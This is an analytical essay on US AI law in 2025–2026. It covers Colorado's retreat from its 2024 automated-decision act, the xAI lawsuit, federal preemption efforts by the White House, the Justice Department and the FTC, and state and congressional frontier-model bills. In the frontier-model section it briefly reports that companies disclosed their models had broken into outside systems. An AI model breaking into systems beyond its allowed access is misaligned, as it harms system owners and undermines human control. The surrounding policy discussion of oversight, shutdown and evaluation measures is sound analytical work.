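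Seven legislators in the two chambers voted against the bill, compared with 29 against the original act. The Colorado General Assembly's text of the bill lists 19 of the 35 senators as sponsors, including seven Republicans. Titone and Manny Rutinel, who had sponsored the 2024 act in the House, also sponsored its replacement.

The Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* gives the sponsors' reasons for supporting the bill. They argued that people who lose a job, a home or health care because of automated technology should be able to learn what went into the decision and correct mistakes, and that the bill would allow this without being "onerous" for developers or businesses. James Coleman, the Senate president, said it reflected "years of work" to find the right approach. The announcement is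 a party's case for its own bill, but it accurately describes the compromise, in which the legislature gave up the duties to prevent discrimination, which companies had fought hardest, and kept duties toward individuals.

Federal pressure also contributed to the retreat, but it came too late to have started it. Trump's December 2025 executive order singled out the 2024 act. In April 2026, a federal court blocked the act's enforcement in xAI's lawsuit. The state's attorney general had joined the company in asking for this, according to the National Law Review. But Polis had wanted the act changed since the day he signed it, and the working group finished its draft before the court acted. The order and the lawsuit probably made the act's defenders more willing to settle.

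Colorado's 2024 act never took effect, but it may be the main reason the state got the rights in the deal that replaced it. In March, companies expected the act's duties to begin on June 30 unless the legislature passed something else, so accepting rules on notice, explanation and human review was the less burdensome option. Lenders made a similar calculation in 2003, when a federal bar on state credit-reporting rules was about to expire. Companies that oppose the federal Algorithmic Accountability Act have faced no such deadline and can defeat the bill by waiting.

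Colorado's penalties for violating those rights are heavier than New York City's. The state treats a violation as a deceptive trade practice, and a court can impose up to $20,000 for each one. A company that failed to send explanations to 130 rejected applicants could in theory owe $2.6 million. But a company that corrects a violation within the 60-day correction period will pay no civil penalty, although the attorney general can still ask a court to prevent a repeat, according to the Colorado General Assembly (2026).

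### The rules still to come

Much depends on the attorney general's rules, which are due by January 1, 2027. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office took informal comments until July 13, filed a draft on August 11 and promised a revised one by September 23. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set the public hearing for October 26. That left a little over nine weeks before the deadline to consider the last comments and adopt final rules, so employers will have very little time to adapt to them.

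MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that the draft gives businesses more specific instructions on disclosure and human review. The review rules matter most, because if employers can easily refuse a review, applicants will get little more than a letter. Polis and Weiser both leave office in January, so their successors will decide how strictly to enforce the law.

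The rulemaking also covers a second law, the Chatbot Safety Act, which Colorado legislators passed in the same month as SB 26-189. Companies that run chatbots must estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from sexual content, follow set procedures when a user mentions suicide and report to the attorney general every year. Legislators required these yearly reports even though they had just dropped yearly assessments for employers, which counts against the claim that states retreat whenever a rule becomes expensive. States seem more willing to impose costs when the victims are children, as Congress was with intimate images.

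### What Colorado adds to federal law

One reply to the skeptical view is that even the reduced Colorado law gives people rights they lack under federal law, and for jobs this is largely true. No federal law generally requires an employer to tell applicants that software ranked them low or to have a person reconsider them. But when an employer bases a decision on an outside report, such as a background check, federal credit-reporting law already requires notice and lets the applicant dispute errors.

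The gain is smaller for loans. Since the 1970s, federal law has required lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, normally within 30 days of the application. Rejected borrowers in Colorado will gain a human review and an account of the software's role, but they were already entitled to reasons. In effect, Colorado has extended part of an old lending rule to employment, housing, insurance and other fields. The Colorado General Assembly also lists a right to request the personal data the software used, which should make errors easier to find.

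### Whether early laws spread or changed practice

Supporters of early laws also expect them to spread, but broader laws have spread less than narrow ones. In 2020, the year after Illinois acted, Maryland barred employers from using facial recognition in job interviews without the applicant's signed consent. New Jersey legislators introduced a bill on audits of hiring tools in 2022 that resembled New York City's law, but it lapsed. Colorado's 2024 act was the most widely discussed model, but Virginia and Texas backed away from similar bills.

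There is less evidence that the laws changed what companies do. HireVue stopped analyzing applicants' faces around 2020, soon after the Illinois law took effect, but it had also faced an FTC complaint and much bad publicity, and it said that facial analysis added little to its predictions. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for New York City jobs, in order to comply with the law. Recruiters evaluated those applicants instead, but whether they were fairer than the software is unknown.

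Auditors reported broader effects. One told Groves and colleagues that the law, though highly imperfect, had led clients to think about responsible AI, and that audits gave each company a single document describing its system. Others said they had sold clients training and advice on handling data. The auditors have reason to believe in services they sell, but they also described the law's failings. One said it would be easy to choose rows of a client's data that gave "stellar results". Another compared the law to a first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made before the better ones.

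California has gone further than any of the three places, mostly through agencies. Since October 2025, its employment discrimination rules have required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, and a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias. The state's privacy agency requires larger businesses to assess the risks of using automated technology for important decisions, and the first assessments of existing systems are due by the end of 2027. From January 1, 2027, when Colorado's law also takes effect, those businesses must give people notice and, in many cases, a way to opt out. *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in July that employers there faced increasingly complex rules.

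These duties resemble the Algorithmic Accountability Act more closely than anything now in force in Illinois, New York City or Colorado. They derive more from the privacy measure that California voters approved in 2020 than from any of those laws. The legislature, where Bauer-Kahan's impact assessment bills failed, did not have to vote on them. The privacy agency narrowed the duties before adopting them. Its notice and opt-out rules now apply only when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, so an employer can avoid them by having a recruiter with real authority review each score.

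## Whether courts and the White House can block state laws without Congress

Congress twice declined in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, so President Trump tried to do it without Congress. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), the executive order he signed on December 11, told several federal agencies to challenge, discourage or override state AI laws. Since then, the Justice Department has joined a company's lawsuit against Colorado and the FTC has proposed a policy statement on preemption. Neither step has overturned a state law.

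### What an executive order can do

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, and it can override state law only where the Constitution or a federal statute gives the president that power. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had told state courts to follow an international court's ruling on Mexican prisoners who had not learned of their right to contact their consulate. Texas refused to reopen one prisoner's case. The Court sided with Texas because Congress had not given the president the power to override the state's procedures.

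Trump's order tells officials to use their existing powers and to draft a proposal for Congress, which the White House released in March 2026. The order does not claim to cancel any state law. It also barred the proposal from seeking to displace state laws on child safety or a state's own use of AI, and most state laws on data center infrastructure.

### What the agencies had to do

The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department created it a day before the deadline, in a January 9 memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The task force can argue that a state law interferes with interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful, but a judge has to agree before the law is blocked.

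The Justice Department first intervened against a state AI law in April, when it joined xAI's suit against Colorado (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). In November it created another task force, to police the misuse of AI (Dille, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, 2026). This work is closer to what state attorneys general have been doing.

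The Commerce Department had 90 days, until March 11, to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list had to include any law that requires AI models to alter truthful outputs, or that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A law on the list would stay in force, but two other parts of the order depend on the list.

One tool is a condition on federal broadband money. States with a law on the list would lose "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after a state pays to build its networks. The administration had cut the cost of construction plans, which left roughly $20 billion of the $42.5 billion program unspent. A state entitled to a hypothetical 2% of that $20 billion would have $400 million at stake.

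The condition is legally weak because Congress, not the president, sets the terms on which states receive federal money. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court said that these terms must be clear to states when they accept the money. The part of the 2021 infrastructure law that created the broadband program does not mention AI, and the Senate removed the 2025 moratorium, which would have tied the program's money to state AI laws. The government's best reply is that the 2021 law gives Commerce some discretion over how states use leftover funds. Trump's order asks for the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", so its drafters seem to have expected a dispute.

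The order also tells other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants. A state that already had an offending law could get a grant by agreeing not to enforce the law while the grant lasted.

The other part that depends on the list involves the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, cable and broadcasting companies. Within 90 days of the list's publication, the FCC's chairman must open a proceeding on a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. A binding FCC rule can displace state law only where Congress has given the agency power over the subject. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the agency could not bar states from making net neutrality rules after it had disclaimed its own authority to impose them. Such rules require internet providers to treat all traffic equally.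 The FCC's statute covers communication by wire and radio, and the agency would have to explain why the statute also covers a company that trains an AI model.

### The FTC's theory of preemption

The order also gave the FTC 90 days to issue a policy statement, but the commission took until July. It voted 2 to 0 to issue the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal and took comments until July 31. The commission reasons that AI companies lead users to expect the most accurate output their systems can give, so a company that secretly steers the output toward some other goal deceives those users, which the FTC Act forbids. It argues that a state law requiring such steering conflicts with the act and is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

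Suppose a vendor advertises software that ranks applicants by their likely job performance. The software lowers scores for gaps in employment, which hurts mothers, so the vendor removes the penalty to avoid liability in Colorado and does not tell its customers. On the FTC's theory, the vendor may have deceived those customers, and trying to obey Colorado law is no defense.

But the vendor could tell them. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the FTC accepts that a truthful and prominent disclosure can avoid liability. If so, a company can obey both the state and the federal law, which avoids the most direct kind of conflict. The law firm expects the FTC to argue instead that laws like Colorado's obstruct the federal act's purpose, because they push developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully. To agree, a court would have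 to believe that Congress meant its general 1938 ban on deceptive business practices to limit state rules against discrimination.

The FTC's authority is also in doubt. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), writing for 21 attorneys general, cited *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), which held that an agency can preempt state law only within the power Congress has delegated to it. *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) is an even closer precedent. The Food and Drug Administration had claimed, in the introduction to a rule on drug labels, that federal labeling rules preempted lawsuits in state courts. The Supreme Court gave that claim no weight and let a patient who had lost her arm after an injection keep her award against the drug's maker. The FTC's proposal is weaker still because it does not accompany a binding rule.

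EFF (2026), a digital rights group, also argued that the proposed policy would violate the First Amendment by making the commission a judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. ICLE, a law and economics research center, wrote to the commission about the First Amendment's limits on AI regulation.

The proposal could still affect companies if the FTC adopts it, because an investigation is expensive even when the agency's theory is wrong. The commission also directs its argument at Colorado's 2026 replacement law, because a vendor may share liability under that law when its customers discriminate. A vendor would therefore have some reason to worry about the FTC if it changed its software to reduce that risk, and about Colorado if it didn't.

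### xAI's suit and the order of April 27

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026, to stop the 2024 act before it took effect. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) counts six constitutional claims, which concern free speech, interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection.

The Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government an unconditional right to join an equal protection case if the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. That may explain why the department relied on equal protection instead of the arguments about commerce and federal regulations that Trump's order emphasized.

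On April 27, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung suspended the deadlines in xAI's case against Colorado's AI act, an order that Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* described as a pause on the law. The two sides had jointly asked for the suspension, partly because legislators might soon replace the act, and Weiser had agreed not to enforce it in the meantime. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, Chung granted the motion because it would save the parties money and would not harm anyone outside the case. He did not decide whether the act was constitutional, and xAI had not yet filed its motion for a preliminary injunction, which would stop enforcement while the case continued.

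The order also covers any replacement that legislators passed in the same session, so it applies to the 2026 law. xAI must file its motion, and amend its complaint if necessary, within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. The attorney general may not investigate or punish any violation that occurs before the court rules on the motion or within 14 days afterward.

Weiser therefore gave up more than a few weeks of enforcement. If Colorado adopts its rules on January 1, 2027, xAI has until January 29 to file. If the judge then rules on April 15, the state can act only on violations after April 29. An employer that rejected 130 applicants in February without explanation would never face the state's penalties for it. The order's wording does not limit this protection to xAI. However, the law still takes effect on January 1, and applicants can still sue under older discrimination laws.

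By mid-November 2026 the docket showed no injunction motion and no ruling on any claim. The only new activity since April came in October, when a lawyer withdrew. Weiser's successor will inherit both the case and the agreement in January.

### Free speech

xAI argues that building a model involves expressive choices, such as which data to use and which answers to reward, and that Colorado would force it to build the state's views on fairness into Grok. Baker Botts notes that xAI relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. NetChoice, a technology trade group, cites its own case, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Court said that the First Amendment protects a social media platform's choices about which posts to display.

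Colorado's best answer is that the 2024 act regulated decisions about jobs, loans and housing. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court explained that a ban on hiring discrimination can require an employer to take down a sign that reads "White Applicants Only", because the law targets conduct and affects speech only incidentally. A job applicant's score of 41, sent only to a recruiter, seems closer to conduct than to a newspaper's choice of articles.

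xAI has a better argument about chatbots. The 2024 act exempted those that merely answer questions, but only if the company had a policy against generating "discriminatory or harmful" content. A company could reasonably complain that the state was rewarding it for restricting what its chatbot says.

The other free speech question is how much a state can make companies disclose. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require a business to include factual, uncontroversial information about its services in its advertising if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts have been stricter when companies must express opinions on contested subjects. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation.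 It also ruled against a requirement that online businesses assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content.

That last ruling could threaten impact assessments in general, including those in the Algorithmic Accountability Act. But the court objected to making companies judge which content was harmful, and comparing the pass rates of men and women does not require a company to judge anyone's opinions. Colorado's 2026 law should be even safer, since most of what companies must tell applicants is factual, such as which software they used and how to request a review.

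xAI has already tested a similar argument in California, where developers of generative AI must publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. It sued in December 2025, claiming that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. A federal judge refused a preliminary injunction in March 2026, and xAI appealed. The refusal is not a final judgment, and a ruling in California would not bind a court in Colorado. It is nevertheless a bad sign for any attack on Colorado's 2026 rule that vendors tell their customers which categories of data they used.

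Other challengers won in August 2025, when a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes. One violated the First Amendment, and the other conflicted with a 1996 federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post. So courts can block state AI laws without a new act of Congress, and the laws most at risk are those controlling what people can publish.

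### Interstate commerce and vagueness

Judges have long held that Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce implies a limit on the states, known as the dormant Commerce Clause. xAI, a Nevada company with headquarters in California and no offices in Colorado, argues that Colorado is regulating work done entirely elsewhere. NetChoice complains that the 2024 act could reach a developer whose system affected a single Colorado resident.

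*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) makes this claim much harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in tight pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers argued that California was in effect regulating barns in Iowa and North Carolina. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the idea that a state law is nearly always invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state. States still may not favor their own companies over outsiders, but Colorado's act treated in-state and out-of-state developers alike.

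xAI could still argue that the act's burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits, a test that comes from a 1970 case about cantaloupes. Six of the nine justices in *Ross* were willing to keep some form of that test, although the farmers lost anyway. xAI would need evidence of cost. A developer that had to train a separate model for Colorado would have a serious complaint. One that had to write a few documents and add a setting for Colorado customers would not.

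The company might do better with the narrower argument that the law directly regulates transactions with no connection to the state, since the Court in *Ross* distinguished such laws. But a law about hiring for jobs in Denver has an obvious connection to Colorado, even if someone wrote the software in California.

The vagueness claim rests on the Due Process Clause, which requires a law to give people fair notice of what it forbids. According to the Mealey's article *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*, xAI argued that the 2024 act did not adequately define "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" or "historical discrimination", and that leaving enforcement to one official invited arbitrary decisions. The act did define the first two terms but not the third, and it was unclear what "reasonable care" required of a software developer.

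Courts usually tolerate this much uncertainty in business regulation. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said economic rules face a looser vagueness test because companies can be expected to study the law and can often ask an agency to clarify it. Negligence law has also used "reasonable care" for well over a century. The test becomes stricter when a law restricts speech, so the vagueness claim depends partly on the free speech claim. The 2026 law also has vague terms, such as "commercially reasonable", but the attorney general's rules may clarify them before a judge considers them.

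### Equal protection

xAI and the Justice Department both object that the 2024 act treated some discrimination as acceptable. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination left out efforts to widen a pool of applicants or customers to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The department also made a broader argument, which its Justice Department press release summarizes as an objection to making AI companies prevent unintentional disparate impact. Almost any system will produce some gap between groups, and a company that fears liability for the gap will adjust the system until it shrinks. Then, the department's complaint argues, "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

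Recent cases give this argument some force. The Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions in 2023. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), it ruled for a mostly white group of New Haven firefighters after the city threw out a promotion exam because too few Black candidates had done well. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in a concurrence that the Court would one day have to decide whether disparate impact rules are compatible with equal protection.

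The Court has not done so, and in 2015 it upheld disparate impact claims in housing while warning against numerical quotas. The department's broad argument would also endanger Title VII, which bans unjustified disparate impact in employment. If Colorado violates the Constitution by making companies look for such effects, it is hard to see how Title VII complies with it.

A company can also reduce a gap without treating anyone differently by race or sex. Suppose software passes 40% of men and 30% of women, partly because it penalizes career breaks. Federal law has barred separate passing scores for men and women since 1991, but the employer could drop the penalty for everyone if career breaks do not predict performance. The Justice Department's argument is strongest when a company has no neutral fix and is tempted to adjust scores quietly.

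The act's exemption for efforts to increase diversity was probably its weakest point. Colorado could argue that it only declined to punish those efforts, and that the Equal Protection Clause restricts governments, not private companies. But in *Reitman v. Mulkey* (1967) the Supreme Court struck down a California measure that protected private owners who refused to sell or rent homes to people because of their race, reasoning that the state had encouraged discrimination. A judge could apply that reasoning to Colorado and strike down the exemption, perhaps leaving the rest of the act in place.

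The court may never answer these questions in this case. The 2026 law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which was the department's main target. If xAI amends its complaint, it will have to argue that rules on notice, correction and human review are unconstitutional, and its free speech and vagueness claims fit those rules better.

### Whether the threat of suits changed what states did

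Fifteen days after xAI sued, Weiser agreed not to enforce Colorado's act, and within five weeks of the suit the state had replaced it. The governor's working group had proposed the repeal in March, before xAI filed, so the timing alone does not show that the suit caused it. Weiser also gave up little at first, since the act would not have taken effect until June 30 and a year earlier he had asked legislators to postpone it. The suit's clearest effect is that enforcement of the 2026 replacement law is suspended, though legislators had not yet written that law when Weiser agreed.

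Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, chose to defend his state's ban on AI tools that generate realistic nude images from photographs of people. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, over the ban, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the judge refused a temporary order on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law passed to sue. The judge did not discuss whether the law was constitutional, and xAI appealed. The case suggests that defending a state law may be easier than the threat of a lawsuit implies, though a ban on fake nudes is easier to defend than Colorado's act was.

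Many states have also kept regulating AI. On October 1, Connecticut began enforcing a law that requires employers to say in mass layoff notices whether AI was involved (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026). Two weeks later, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI over the safety of its products under their states' ordinary consumer protection laws (Zweifel-Keegan, *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*). Weiser signed the letter against the FTC's preemption theory three months after his agreement with xAI.

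Utah is better evidence of deterrence, because its frontier AI bill died after the White House sent a letter opposing it. But that was political pressure from a Republican administration on a Republican legislature, without a lawsuit.

Most state AI bills failed even before Trump's order, so counting failed bills would not show whether the order deterred states. If 30 of 100 bills on automated decisions passed their first chamber in 2025 and only 15 of 100 did in 2026 (invented figures), lobbying or Colorado's retreat could explain the drop just as well. A larger drop in states with more leftover broadband money would point to the funding threat. So would a drop in bills on hiring and lending but not in bills on child safety, which the order told officials to leave alone in their proposal to Congress. However, child safety bills are also more popular, which could explain that difference.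 Hearing transcripts would help most, because they could contain direct evidence of deterrence, such as a sponsor saying that they removed a duty from a bill because the state could not afford to defend it in court.

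## Where rules for frontier models are likely to come from

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models since 2025, but Utah's bill failed in 2026 after the White House opposed it. Congress has passed no such law, although several bills were pending by December 2026. The White House spent most of 2025 arguing against AI rules but has begun to set deadlines for AI companies itself.

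New rules in 2027 could come from any of these three, and which one looks most likely depends on what counts as a rule. The White House has a lot of influence over AI companies but little clear power to punish them, while a state can fine a company but has little say over whether a dangerous model reaches the public.

### From a veto to three state laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS notes that the bill would also have required owners of large computing clusters to check who their customers were.

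Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He then commissioned a report from outside experts, who stressed transparency. Wiener wrote a second bill, SB 53, around that idea. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

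Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for missing small, specialized models, but SB 53, which he signed, covers no more of them. It has the same computing threshold, and most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. SB 1047's heavier duties were therefore probably a bigger obstacle than its scope.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework that explains which capabilities it would treat as dangerous, how it tests for them, and how it protects its model weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of the model. It must also publish a report on each new model at release and tell the state about serious incidents. The law protects employees who report dangers.

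The law mostly holds companies to their own promises. If a developer's framework says the company will not release a model that gives detailed help with a biological weapon, and the company releases one anyway, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The case would be much weaker if the framework had said only that the company would "consider" a delay. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 18 hours, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

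New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Early versions would have required outside audits, protected whistleblowers and stopped developers from releasing models that posed too great a risk. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December had none of these provisions and adopted California's thresholds. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois then went further than California or New York in 2026. Its law, SB 315, makes large developers hire independent auditors, and the auditors can face penalties too. The Future of Privacy Forum says the law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, as in New York, while CSIS says it gives them 15 days, as in California.

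| Bill or law | Models and companies covered | Outside audit | Time to report an incident | Highest penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in computing costs | Required | 72 hours | 30% of the model's computing cost, for repeat violations | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ calculations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Optional | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
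| New York RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Optional | 72 hours | $3 million for repeat violations | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ calculations; audits only for large developers | Required | 72 hours or 15 days (accounts differ) | $3 million for repeat violations | Passed in 2026 |

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) make the best case for the state route in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53. AI companies know far more about their models than any legislature does, and the technology changes so fast that detailed rules could soon be useless. Waiting for better evidence is also risky. A law that makes companies disclose what they do and lets the state check their disclosures produces evidence that later laws can use. New York and Illinois have copied much of SB 53, and Congress can learn from all three states.

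The report also acknowledges that SB 53 is only a first step. California still needs more capacity to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a way to address AI systems that could automate AI research. It is hard for outsiders to judge how well the state enforces the law because companies send their incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential, and the office's yearly summaries don't start until 2027.

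The threshold may also miss important models. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models had passed 10²⁶ calculations by May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. These outside estimates could be wrong, but if they are close, the state laws may not cover Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that alarmed the White House in April because it could find thousands of flaws in widely used software.

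None of the three states can order a company to keep a model off the market. Anthropic chose to give Mythos only to a limited set of vetted organizations, but another company might have released it to the public. CSIS points out that no authority could have forced Anthropic to limit access.

### Why modest laws passed

CSIS concludes that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that matched what companies were already doing became law. Besides the changes in New York, California's legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require companies to hire outside evaluators, then removed that requirement before the final vote. The full shutdown requirement has not reappeared in any of the newer state bills that CSIS compared.

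The history of frontier model rules closely resembles that of automated decision laws. Colorado's 2024 act and California's SB 1047 both relied on a duty of reasonable care, and the Democratic governors of both states thought the measures went too far. Jared Polis signed Colorado's act and Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but both then turned to advisers, and both states ended up with disclosure laws.

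The companies' influence also resembles their influence on earlier AI laws. While the states were debating their bills, Anthropic published a proposed transparency framework that it said was meant for legislators. A company that already publishes a safety framework loses little from a law that requires one, just as Pymetrics lost little from New York City's audits.

The CSIS finding is still a generalization from a handful of bills, and Illinois is an exception because its law requires audits, which companies had kept out of the other two laws. CSIS thinks SB 53 created a lock-in effect, with later bills moving toward California's text once it became law. If so, what a state could pass in 2025 may have depended as much on timing as on any fixed limit to what companies would tolerate.

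The analysis also ends in June 2026, before companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. California will be a good test of whether those incidents changed anything. On December 7, lawmakers there introduced bills that would temporarily ban self-improving AI, set safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The package is closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. Newsom leaves office in January, so a new governor will decide whether to sign it.

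### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed federal proposal. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, seven weeks after they released the longer draft that it came from, which *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, considers fast for Congress on any subject. Companies' duties in the July version grow with their size:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a report on the model when it releases it, and report critical safety incidents.
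- A developer that has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit of whether it did.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also keep an independent verification organization, a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department.

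*Congress moves at tech pace* puts the number of companies in the top tier at roughly five.

An auditor would check whether a company followed its framework, while a licensed evaluator would judge whether the framework was good enough. King argues that using licensed evaluators is better than writing technical standards into a statute, because evaluators can change their methods as models change and the government can draw on specialists it could not easily hire.

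The weak point is the standard the evaluators would apply. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have evaluators judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likely size of each. Suppose an evaluator expects $30 billion in benefits from a model and sees a 1 in 100 chance that it will contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model could pass. Nobody can estimate either number reliably, and the developer, which pays the evaluator, would be the main source of information on the benefits.

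The July text also lets the Commerce Department raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the law will not cover those models unless Congress changes it.

The bill would let the secretary of commerce restrict or suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then for 90 days at a time. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation. But according to Lori Trahan's office, this would become the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. A company could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. This might be the most valuable part of the bill for developers that worry about arbitrary treatment by the White House.

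Trahan released a summary of a revised version on November 19, without Obernolte as a formal partner. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would displace stronger state laws, and Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

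Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote the MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, he had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress had already failed to regulate social media and should not let AI companies regulate themselves. At the time, he proposed putting independent monitors inside every AI company, including those that would not volunteer.

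The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Its sponsors are House Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah. They released an outline on November 19 and, according to Targeted News Service, a draft text on December 2. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders.

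The draft would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a developer's capabilities, or the resources used to develop them, could grow. For example, the center could bar a company from more than doubling its training computation in a year, or require people to approve each experiment an AI system proposed. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

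| Bill | Who evaluates models | Does a model need to meet a federal standard or get approval? | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Licensed private evaluators | No, but companies' frameworks must meet federal minimums | Blocks new state duties in three areas |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Licensed private evaluators | No binding safety standards | Kept |
| MONITOR Act | Private evaluators | Approval before release | Kept |
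| SAFE AI Act draft | Government staff | Federal safety standards | Kept |

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in July 2027, developers would have until January 2029, the month the next president takes office. The secretary's emergency power to stop a dangerous model would begin almost immediately and may be the more important provision until then.

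The advocates' best argument for a federal law is that every other approach depends on somebody's goodwill. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other organizations wrote to Senate leaders to ask for government-set standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor (ARI 2026). They complained that under voluntary transparency, companies disclose only what they choose to. The signers ranged from Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group. A federal law could also stop a release nationwide and pay for testers with security clearances, which state laws cannot do, and a president could not cancel it by executive order.

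### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce the current bills, but Democrats will decide which ones get a markup and a floor vote. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, will probably replace Ted Cruz as its chair, and she is more likely than Cruz to start from what Democrats want. She set out six principles for AI legislation in October (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

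Passing a law is much harder. Democrats need at least 51 seats to control the Senate because the Republican vice president breaks ties. If they had 51 and all voted in favor, they would need nine Republicans to end debate and 16 to override a veto. In the House, an override takes 290 votes if everyone votes, so a hypothetical majority of 230 Democrats would need 60 Republicans.

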